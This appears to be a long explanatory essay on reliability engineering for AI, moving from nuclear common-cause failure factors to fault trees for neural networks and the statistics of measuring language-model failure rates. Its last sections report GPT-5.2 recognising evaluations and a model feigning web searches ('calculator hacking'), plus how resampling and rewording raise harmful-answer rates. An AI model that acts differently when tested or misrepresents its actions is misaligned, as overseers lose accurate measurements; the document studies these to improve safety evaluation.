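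Published figures sometimes come almost entirely from the prior, as they do for steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. The rules for these pumps had included plants with only one, where a joint failure is impossible, until Ma and Kvarfordt corrected them in 2022. Only five plants turned out to have two or more. In fifteen years, those plants had recorded no common-cause failures of the pumps and at most one independent failure.

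Records are better for motor-driven pumps. The estimate of α₂ for failure to start is 0.0107, so about 1 failure event in 93 disables two pumps. In a group of two, α₂ serves the same purpose as β, and this estimate is roughly a tenth of the value in the worked example. With β at 0.0107, the water system would fail on about 3 demands in 10,000.

Even this weak coupling has a large effect on very reliable pumps. If two standby motor-driven pumps failed independently, both would fail to start once in 2.9 million demands. With α₂ included, both fail to start about once in 150,000 demands, 19 times as often, and nearly all of these double failures come from shared causes.

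The 0.0107 figure is an average over events with different causes. Ma and colleagues (2026) group the events by cause, and three of their five categories have values above that average.

| Cause of the failure event | Estimated fraction that disable two motor-driven pumps |
| --- | --- |
| All causes together | 0.0107 |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 0.0152 |
| Human action, including maintenance | 0.0194 |
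| Environment, such as heat or debris | 0.0347 |

The two remaining categories, faults inside the component (including ageing and wear) and a mixed group, lower the average. Debris in the water supply is likely to reach both pumps, but a worn part in one is weak evidence about the condition of the other.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The utilities objected that the average is unfair when the regulator investigates a particular failure. If heat disabled a pump, they argued, the estimated chance that the next pump also fails should not reflect design errors that played no part in the event. Idaho National Laboratory responded by calculating a separate factor for each cause. The overall factor is the average of these, weighted by each cause's share of all failure events, so the regulator's standard risk models can keep using it while investigators use the specific factors.

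The regulator and the laboratory have nevertheless held back from adopting them. Splitting sparse data five ways forces analysts to pool unlike equipment, and the database's categories often do not match the lapse that an investigator is judging. *Modeling Common Cause Failures* (Wishart, 2026), a review of the method for the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute, adds that complicated events do not have a single cause and that the resulting factors have wide uncertainty. The laboratory plans no more research on the method.

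It favors a simpler change, replacing the single prior for all equipment with a separate prior for each kind. The priors for pumps and generators are 40–70% lower than the general one. Those for valves are 20–100% higher, and those for strainers, which catch debris in cooling water, are two to three times higher. The differences usually shrink once analysts add the records for each kind of equipment. The next update, due in 2026, will use the new priors with data from 2011 to 2025.

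The NRC also changed how it treats sites with several reactors. Some risk models allowed one reactor's diesel generators to supply another and applied the ordinary alpha factors across all the generators. However, the database records events reactor by reactor, and a preliminary review found that only about 10% of them involved similar equipment in different reactors. Since December 2025 the NRC has instructed analysts, in the handbook, to multiply the factors by 0.1 when the group spans reactors, until the laboratory produces proper estimates. Analysts are also supposed to treat the adjustment as a key uncertainty and test how much it affects the results.

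A related change removes double counting. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a two-reactor plant with five diesel generators. The risk models had placed these generators in seven overlapping groups. Under the new rules, each reactor's model keeps one group of three, its own two generators and the site's emergency spare.

Most of these changes lower the estimated risk, but some of the regulator's simplifications tend to underestimate the risk. Its models leave out failures that share a cause across different systems in the same reactor, even where those systems contain the same make of valve or breaker. They also usually put a plant's emergency generators and its spare generator of a different design in separate groups, although the same staff may maintain both. The NRC calls both choices nonconservative.

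The estimates become harder to produce as plants become safer. The database gained about 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Two of the events from that later period were complete. Ma and colleagues warn in a 2026 paper that a new method may become necessary because there will be too few failures to analyse.

### Why software does not fit

The pumps' factor of about 0.01 does not apply to software. Two identical copies of a conventional program produce the same output when given the same input and starting state, so if one fails, the other fails with probability 1.

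Suppose a guidance unit fails on 1 flight in 1,000 because of its hardware and on another 1 in 1,000 because of its software (again, invented figures). An engineer who squares the total rate of 2 in 1,000 will expect to lose both units on 4 flights in a million. The true figure is about 1 in 1,000, or 250 times higher, and almost all of it comes from software failures that affect both units. The beta factor (β) for this pair is 0.5, the share of each unit's failures that software causes. Improving the hardware would raise β, because a larger share of the remaining failures would be common to both units.

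Identical programs can avoid failing together if their inputs differ. Units with their own sensors receive slightly different readings, so a fault that affects only a narrow range of values may cause one unit to fail but not the other. The two Ariane units also had separate sensors, but these measured the same trajectory, and the horizontal bias grew too large in both.

Service records are also a poor guide to how often a software fault will cause a failure. An engineer who counted failures on Ariane 4 would have found no sign of the faulty conversion, which was bound to overflow on Ariane 5's flight path. IEC 61508 therefore limits its method for calculating β to hardware.

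### Nuclear policy on digital controls

American nuclear plants were designed around analogue controls, which many operators want to replace with computers. Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways in which a digital system can cause several failures. Redundant channels may run software with the same fault, which they call an internal common-cause failure. Or one faulty controller may disable several pumps and valves that depend on it, which they call an external common-cause failure. They note that the external kind is a dependency that should be listed by name in the fault tree, like the shared electrical supply.

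In its 2024 fiscal year, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory whether operating records could be used to estimate failure rates and common-cause factors for digital controls. The study was still unfinished in July 2026, so the NRC has no established figure for software equivalent to the 0.0107 for pumps.

The commissioners who head the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its licensing policy on software faults in 1993, in response to a staff paper called SECY-93-087. An applicant has to assume that a software fault disables all the redundant channels at once, and work through each accident in the plant's safety analysis on that assumption. If the fault would defeat a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function, with documented reasons to think the same fault is unlikely to affect it. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that are independent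 of the safety computers.

The Commission regarded such failures as unlikely enough to relax some of the usual rules. Applicants may use realistic assumptions in the analysis instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, and the backup equipment need not meet the full safety grade if its quality is sufficient.

In May 2023, in response to another staff paper, SECY-22-0076, the Commission began allowing applicants to use risk analysis to decide how much protection is needed against a postulated software failure, and to rely on design measures other than a diverse backup if they can justify them. The justification has to be stronger where the failure would add more to the plant's risk. Applicants still begin by assuming that every copy of the software has failed.

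## Whether a trained network has parts with their own failure rates

A fault tree needs parts with measured failure rates. A trained network has no list of parts, but it has internal divisions, and researchers often remove one to see how the rest of the network behaves. These experiments are the best evidence on whether any of the divisions could serve as a component in a fault tree.

### Four tests for a component

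The practice with pumps and generators suggests four tests that a part has to pass before its failure rate can go into a fault tree:

- **Boundary.** An engineer can say what belongs to the part and what does not.
- **Failure criterion.** An engineer can tell whether the part has failed without looking at whether the whole system failed.
- **Separate rate.** Someone can count the part's failures and demands (or running hours) apart from the system's.
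- **Transfer.** The rate still holds, at least roughly, when the part works in another system.

A standby pump passes all four, though the failure rate of pumps at one plant is only a rough guide to the rate at another. A pump that does not start has failed, even if the reactor did not need the water.

### Chips

The hardware that runs a model has parts whose errors can be counted separately. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days in Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. They counted logged errors separately for units of the chip such as its memory, its links to neighbouring chips and its control processor. They treated identical messages from one chip within five seconds as a single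 error.

Memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the chip's hardware. The control processor was the least reliable unit, and over 99% of its errors disabled the chip. An error in communication with the power-management unit had an 82% chance of causing a memory-management error, which then ended the user's job 97% of the time. An engineer could include this sequence of errors in a fault tree.

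Delta's error rates may be a poor guide to a data centre that runs one language model around the clock, because its chips ran all kinds of scientific work and were on average only 20–51% busy, depending on the type of chip. For a large training run, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which collects figures from elsewhere, reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. That is about 20 interruptions per million chip-hours, the same order of magnitude as the 8 failures per million hours of a standby pump after its first hour of running.

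Some hardware faults cause silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without signaling or logging an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that such errors get past the error-correcting codes that protect memory. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the problem caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Llama 3's training and appeared every week or two while Google trained its Gemini models.

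Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU to see what these errors look like. About half of the corrupted values were zero, and only 1% were infinities or "not a number", the special values that software checks often look for. The simulation doesn't measure how often the errors occur, and estimates of that remain rough. *Unix Tools* puts the share of Meta's machines with silent corruption at about 1 in 1,000.

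Running a calculation on two chips and comparing the results detects such a fault, and running it on three can correct the fault by majority vote. This doubles or triples the computation, and it works because these failures are random.

### Single weights

Llama-7B, an open language model, has about seven billion weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of them to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its text turned to gibberish. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%. When the researchers instead kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 other largest weights, average accuracy fell only to 69%.

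A super weight is a single parameter whose removal greatly reduces a model's accuracy. "The Super Weight in Large Language Models" lists between one and six for each open model in its directory. A super weight produces one very large value, which passes through the later layers at the same size whatever the input. When the weight was removed, restoring that value by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also affects the output in other ways.

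Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the published super weights badly damaged all five models they tried. In the smallest, OLMo-1B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 13 to about 48,000. Zeroing the two largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect, and they conclude that super weights are not universal. Their evidence does not establish this, because they chose those weights by size. Yu and colleagues had already shown that size is a poor guide, and had found super weights by looking for the large values these weights produce. The five other models may have super weights elsewhere.

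The apparent damage also depends on the measure. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by about 4,400, but its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

A weight has the clearest boundary of any candidate, since it is a single number, but it has no failure criterion. Training sets its value, and in normal use only a hardware fault changes it. A fault that changed one of Llama-7B's weights at random would have about a one in seven billion chance of hitting the super weight.

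To build a fault tree, an analyst needs to know how often a part fails and how its failure affects the system. A removal experiment measures the effect but not the frequency.

Subramanian and colleagues also found that a super weight is of little use without the weights around it. When they retrained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science questions dropped from 61% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Retraining 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same layers raised it from 61% to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

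### Layers

Layers are much larger divisions, which programmers write into the network. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. At the end, the network turns the total into a score for every token, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability.

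McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing an important layer usually reduces a model's output by less than that layer contributed. If layers worked like pipes in series, the reduction would be at least as large as the contribution. The researchers gave a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced each layer's output in turn with what that layer had produced for a different prompt, and measured how every later layer's contribution to the model's preferred answer changed.

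For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than it had before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally push down the preferred answer's logit but now pushed it down less.

Researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that the others depend less on them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Because of compensation, the effect of losing a layer depends on the layers that remain. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the component responsible for an answer is the layer that normally produces it or the circuits that compensate when that layer is gone.

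Layers also offset one another in an intact network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare the contributions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven families of open models studied, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer partly undoes what the previous one added. The pattern was missing in GPT-2 and Phi. It develops during training, and a layer's correction grows when experimenters strengthen the previous layer's contribution.

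A layer therefore has a clear boundary in the program but no obvious failure criterion. Suppose layer 12 adds something that points to a wrong answer and layer 13 removes most of it. Corrections like this happen on nearly every token, so it is hard to call what layer 12 did a failure. We could count a failure of layer 12 only when the final answer is wrong, but then we would be counting the whole network's failures.

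### Attention heads and neurons

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which process the text separately, and a feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Heads and neurons are small enough that researchers can sometimes tell what a particular one does. For example, researchers often study how models complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain heads attend to the right name and raise its logit.

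One head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, normally contributes only 0.07 to the gap between the two names' logits, according to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). After experimenters remove the main heads, its contribution rises to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stays near zero.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of compensation also works in larger models. They used six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the name-finding heads to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how much the gap between the two names shrank. The table shows four of the six models. For the last column, they also held the main compensating heads at their normal output to keep them from compensating.

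| Weights in the model | Contribution removed (logits) | Loss at the output | Loss with the responses blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two small models, the gap between the names grew slightly after the damage. In the largest, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. An engineer who measured the effect of losing these heads in the smallest model would badly underestimate the effect in the largest, although the two models share a design and training data. Heads therefore fail the transfer test here, at least on the one type of sentence that Gupta and colleagues used.

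Developers deliberately do similar damage when they compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the name-finding heads to 4 bits. In the smallest model, 55% of the loss in the heads' contribution reached the output, compared with 91% in the largest.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it is wrong to picture a "backup" part as a spare that waits until it is needed. Removing a part is an all-or-nothing change, so it cannot distinguish a spare that switches on from a part that was counteracting the removed one all along. They therefore changed the signal gradually.

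Their task was to judge statements true or false, in four open models from different developers. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict (53–57%). Ahmad and colleagues moved the signal in those neurons step by step from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and measured how 81 later units responded (neurons or combinations of them). In 68 of them the response was close to a straight line:

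contribution to the verdict = b + γλ.

λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (reversed), and b and γ are fixed numbers for each unit. γ is negative in 52 units, so these units support the verdict more as the signal weakens. The clearest examples oppose the verdict in the intact model and oppose it less as the signal weakens. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The responses level off beyond full reversal, and the formula no longer holds.

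The head in GPT-2 small fits this account, since a rise from 0.07 to 0.21 after a removal could equally be a spare switching on or one end of a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in that model's name-finding circuit. Seven showed a straight-line relationship, all with negative γ.

This arrangement differs from pump redundancy because, on every input, the compensating unit's output depends on the signal it compensates for.

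### The experts of a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Experts look more promising as parts with their own failure rates, because each has a boundary and the router's choices can be logged as demands. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts in open models are pivotal, which makes them similar to the super weight but on a larger scale.

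But the router's log contains only the demands on each expert, not the failures. An expert's output is a list of numbers that has no correct answer to compare it with and is useful only to the later layers that trained alongside it. A tester therefore cannot test an expert on its own, as a manufacturer can test a pump.

### Wrong answers without a failed part

A network's weights do not wear out as a pump's bearing does, and a copy loaded today has the same weights as one loaded from the same file a year ago.

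A model can wrongly tell a customer that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol even when the chips multiply correctly, the weights are exactly as the developer released them, and every head and layer does the calculation those weights specify. Replacing the server would not fix the error, because the new one would load the same weights.

This is a design fault, like the conversion error in Ariane 5's software, but it is harder to locate. The Ariane error was in one place in a program, whereas a network's wrong answer may come from the combined effect of billions of weights, none of which is wrong by itself.

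In removal experiments, researchers disable parts of a network on purpose, but these parts almost never break this way in service. An analyst who built a fault tree from these parts alone would wrongly conclude that the model makes mistakes only when the hardware fails.

### Could interpretability supply the parts?

Supporters of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal calculations do, can reply that layers and single neurons are the wrong divisions. The useful parts may be circuits, groups of attention heads and neurons that together do a recognisable job. McGrath and colleagues said in 2023 that the correct unit of analysis was still unclear, and that whole layers were probably too coarse.

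If we know what a circuit is for, we can say when it fails. The name-finding circuit fails when it picks out "John" instead of "Mary". A researcher could count these failures over thousands of sentences, including those where the final answer was right because other parts of the network corrected the error. That would satisfy the failure criterion and give the circuit its own failure rate.

Recent results support some of this. Ahmad and colleagues found similarly small groups of decisive neurons in four separately trained models. They could also estimate from the weights alone which later units respond most strongly to those neurons (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Gupta and colleagues explained, to within a few thousandths of a logit, the difference between what they removed and what the output lost. An engineer can't draw a fault tree without this kind of knowledge about how parts combine.

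Neither study measures how often a part fails in ordinary use. The closest measure is the score Gupta and colleagues used to identify name-finding heads. A head earns half a point on a sentence if it attends most strongly to the right name while the model's own top prediction is that name, and half a point if it links the two mentions of the repeated name. It needs an average of only 0.1 out of 1 to qualify, and 389 heads qualify in the largest model. Such a low score would be unacceptable for a pump, but here several hundred heads share the job. The models favour the right name in at least 99% of sentences, so there are almost no failures to count on this task. The score also depends partly on whether the model's answer was right, so it does not give a rate separate from the system's.

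### Rushby's dependability view

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks assurance requires much more than a few well-understood circuits. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a "dependability perspective" drawn from traditional work on critical systems. On this view, the people who build and assess a system must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and why we can be sure that the implementation is correct. A trained network does not meet this standard because it is produced by training on examples, nobody can analyse the result, and tests cover only a fraction of the possible inputs.

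They contrast this with a "trustworthiness perspective", the view that analysis, testing and restrictions can justify some confidence in a network directly. They see merit in both but prefer to stay close to the dependability end. Mathematical proof, for example, can verify small networks but not ones as large as a language model, and language models also lack a precise specification to verify against.

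The interpretability results of 2026 weaken the claim that networks are opaque, but they fall far short of near-complete understanding. Even on a simple true-or-false task, the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found account for only slightly more than half of the verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate their case when they call language models "completely unpredictable" on the grounds that they lack an explicit model of the world. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Pythia models' near-perfect record on the name sentences.

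They advise relying on a guard, a separate and simpler system that can override the AI. A car's automatic emergency braking, for example, needs only a simple sensor such as radar and some control laws based on how vehicles move. Engineers can assure it for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. It may fail to brake when it should, or brake when it should not and cause a rear-end collision, but both kinds of failure are easy to define and count.

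Ordinary software around a language model can pass most of the four tests in the same way. A program that rejects payments above a fixed limit has a boundary and a specification, and testers can run it without the model. It is most likely to fail the transfer test, because a failure rate measured on one operational profile (the distribution of inputs in use) may not hold on another. If the program checking the model is a trained network, it also lacks internal parts with their own failure rates, so engineers have to count the failures of the whole network.

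## What it takes to measure the failure rate of a whole model

Engineers can treat a whole model as one component and count its failures, even if its parts have no failure rates of their own. The component's boundary contains everything that shapes an answer: the weights, the instructions, the sampling settings and any tools the model can use. A demand is one input with one sampled answer. A failure is an answer that breaks a rule the testers wrote beforehand, for example by recommending more than the maximum dose of a medicine.

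### One model, many failure rates

To get the model's probability of failure on demand, we average the failure function θ(x), the chance of failure on input x, over the operational profile:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of (share of demands that are x) × θ(x).

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 office questions and 1 in 100 questions about drug interactions (invented figures). Its overall failure rate depends on how often its users ask each kind of question.

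| Use | Office questions | Drug questions | Failures per 10,000 demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office assistant | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Pharmacy assistant | 20% | 80% | 80 |

The same weights give failure rates that differ by a factor of more than 70. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They noted that the reliability of an operating system varies greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment to another. The conversion is easy in the table only because we know θ for both kinds of question.

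A failure rate also depends on what counts as one demand on the system. Littlewood and Strigini suggest stating the reliability of flight controls per flight instead of per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. If a model takes 300 steps to complete a task, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per step could mean that up to 3% of tasks contain a failure.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each demand, and testers try it on n inputs drawn at random from the profile. If the trials are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, the testers want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the p for which

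(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For example, diesel generators made 597 emergency starts without a failure, which gives a bound of 3/597, or about 1 in 200. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million demands takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the test plan allows for one failure.

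| Claimed failure rate, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Testers also have to judge all these answers, and they usually give this job to another model, which makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If it wrongly flags 1 good answer in 10,000, a test with 3 million trials produces about 300 false alarms for people to check.

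### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Some industries need failure rates far below 1 in a million. The figure most often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is a reasonable requirement for a large fleet, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

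In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculate how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

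They also examined a possible shortcut, the reliability growth model. It extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after one fix and 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

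Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the records of a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the most troublesome faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular concern with neural networks, because developers often fix them by further training, which can change weights the model uses on every input.

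Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it needs to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to see a failure in testing falls to 16 days. A language model is similar because testers can run it much faster than any one customer uses it. But it may have hundreds of millions of customers. At a billion answers a day, a model that fails once in a million answers fails 1,000 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once a day would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

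### Adding evidence from before the test

One reply to this argument is that assessors know more about a program than its test results. They may know that it has run well elsewhere, or that its developers checked the code thoroughly. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessors start with a prior, their estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is, and update it as results come in.

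An optimistic prior can make a weak test look convincing. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them, which reduces this danger. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive formulas for the result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

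Suppose the assessors are 90% confident that a program has practically no faults, and make no claim about the remaining 10%. Before any tests, they can claim only a 90% chance that the program will handle its next million demands without failing. After a million tests without a failure, the formula raises that chance to at least 97.4%.

But it gives only 90.5% for the next 100 million demands. The worst case is now a program that fails about once in 20 million demands, which would probably pass the test and almost certainly fail in service. When a system will be in service for much longer than it was tested, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior evidence.

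That evidence is harder to find for a language model than for a short, carefully checked program. Revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend that assessors estimate a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults at all. This makes sense for a nuclear shutdown system with a few lines of code, but little sense for a model that samples its answers, since such a model usually gives some small probability to a bad answer.

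Littlewood and Strigini also say that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone can show, though it is commonly read as saying that nobody can show one below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit, they say, depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Cheap computing has made much longer tests possible since 1993. The main doubt is now often whether the test setup is realistic and whether it scores the answers correctly.

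### What identical copies change

Copies of a model make long tests much easier. Unlike pumps of one type, they do not vary in quality, so testers can run trials on many copies at once and pool the results as if they came from one. If each answer takes 10 seconds, 3 million trials would take one copy almost a year, but a thousand copies about eight hours.

Each trial must still use a fresh input drawn from the operational profile. Suppose testers instead collect 1,000 inputs and sample 3,000 answers to each. If all 3 million answers are good, the 3/n rule seems to put the failure rate below 1 in a million. But if the model always fails on 1 input in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the collection contains none of those inputs. The testers would then see no failures, even though the true failure rate is a thousand times higher than that bound.

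The n in the 3/n rule is 1,000 here, the number of separate inputs. Repeated sampling measures θ(x) accurately for those inputs, which helps work out how often copies fail together, but it gives no information about inputs the testers never tried.

Milder dependence between trials also weakens the evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can substantially change the results of conservative Bayesian inference.

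### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate rare failures without millions of trials, by extrapolating from the worst inputs in a small test. The method estimates θ(x) for each input, takes the ten highest values and converts each one to a score, −log(−log θ(x)). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Extending the line gives a forecast of θ(x) for the worst input in a much larger deployment.

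The tests of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

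Even with 1,000 test requests, forecasts of the chance that at least one request would succeed were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error that large could easily change whether a system appears to meet its safety target. The deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew their requests from the same source as the tests.

A different approach reduces the number of samples needed to measure θ(x) itself. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal values so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered version and correct for the change. For example, an answer that the altered version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling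 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the weights, and the researchers have tried it only on single questions to fairly small models that do not reason at length before answering.

Estimates of even rarer events can be too low or too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models with only one to four layers. Methods that searched for inputs causing the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. A method that used the network's internal values tended to overestimate. In a safety case, overestimating is the safer error, because an estimate of zero suggests that the failure cannot happen.

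OpenAI has forecast how often new models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with the rates observed after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts for three releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

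For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better on the behaviours whose rates changed most. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

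### What invalidates a measured rate

A change in how people use the model changes the operational profile, even if the weights and instructions stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a release's lifetime than from one release to the next, though some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's own updates to the model's instructions. Forecasts based on older test data were also less accurate. Those based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

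New weights or instructions require a new measurement, because the changed model may fail in new ways. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a record of earlier models' failures would not have included it. Rewording a question can also greatly change the failure rate. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about 1 in a million. They then had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and the estimate for the worst version was 19%. A small edit to a model's instructions might have an equally large effect.

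An attacker chooses inputs that are likely to make the model fail, so the average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the attacker's chances. In the earlier example, the office assistant fails about once in 9,000 demands overall, but once in 100 when someone asks it only about drug interactions. Attackers can also keep trying. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the software always picked the most likely token, the model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A safety case that covers deliberate misuse needs to estimate the highest θ(x) that an attacker could find. Jones and colleagues forecast a version of this maximum, but only for attackers who do not learn from their failed attempts.

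A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It often recognised the tests from exam-style questions and similar clues.

In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, 1.2–26.8% of GPT-5.2's samples included written reasoning that mentioned being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of its real conversations. Detecting a test does not prove that a model changes its behaviour, but if it fails less often when it detects one, the testers measure the wrong θ(x), and running more trials does not correct the error.

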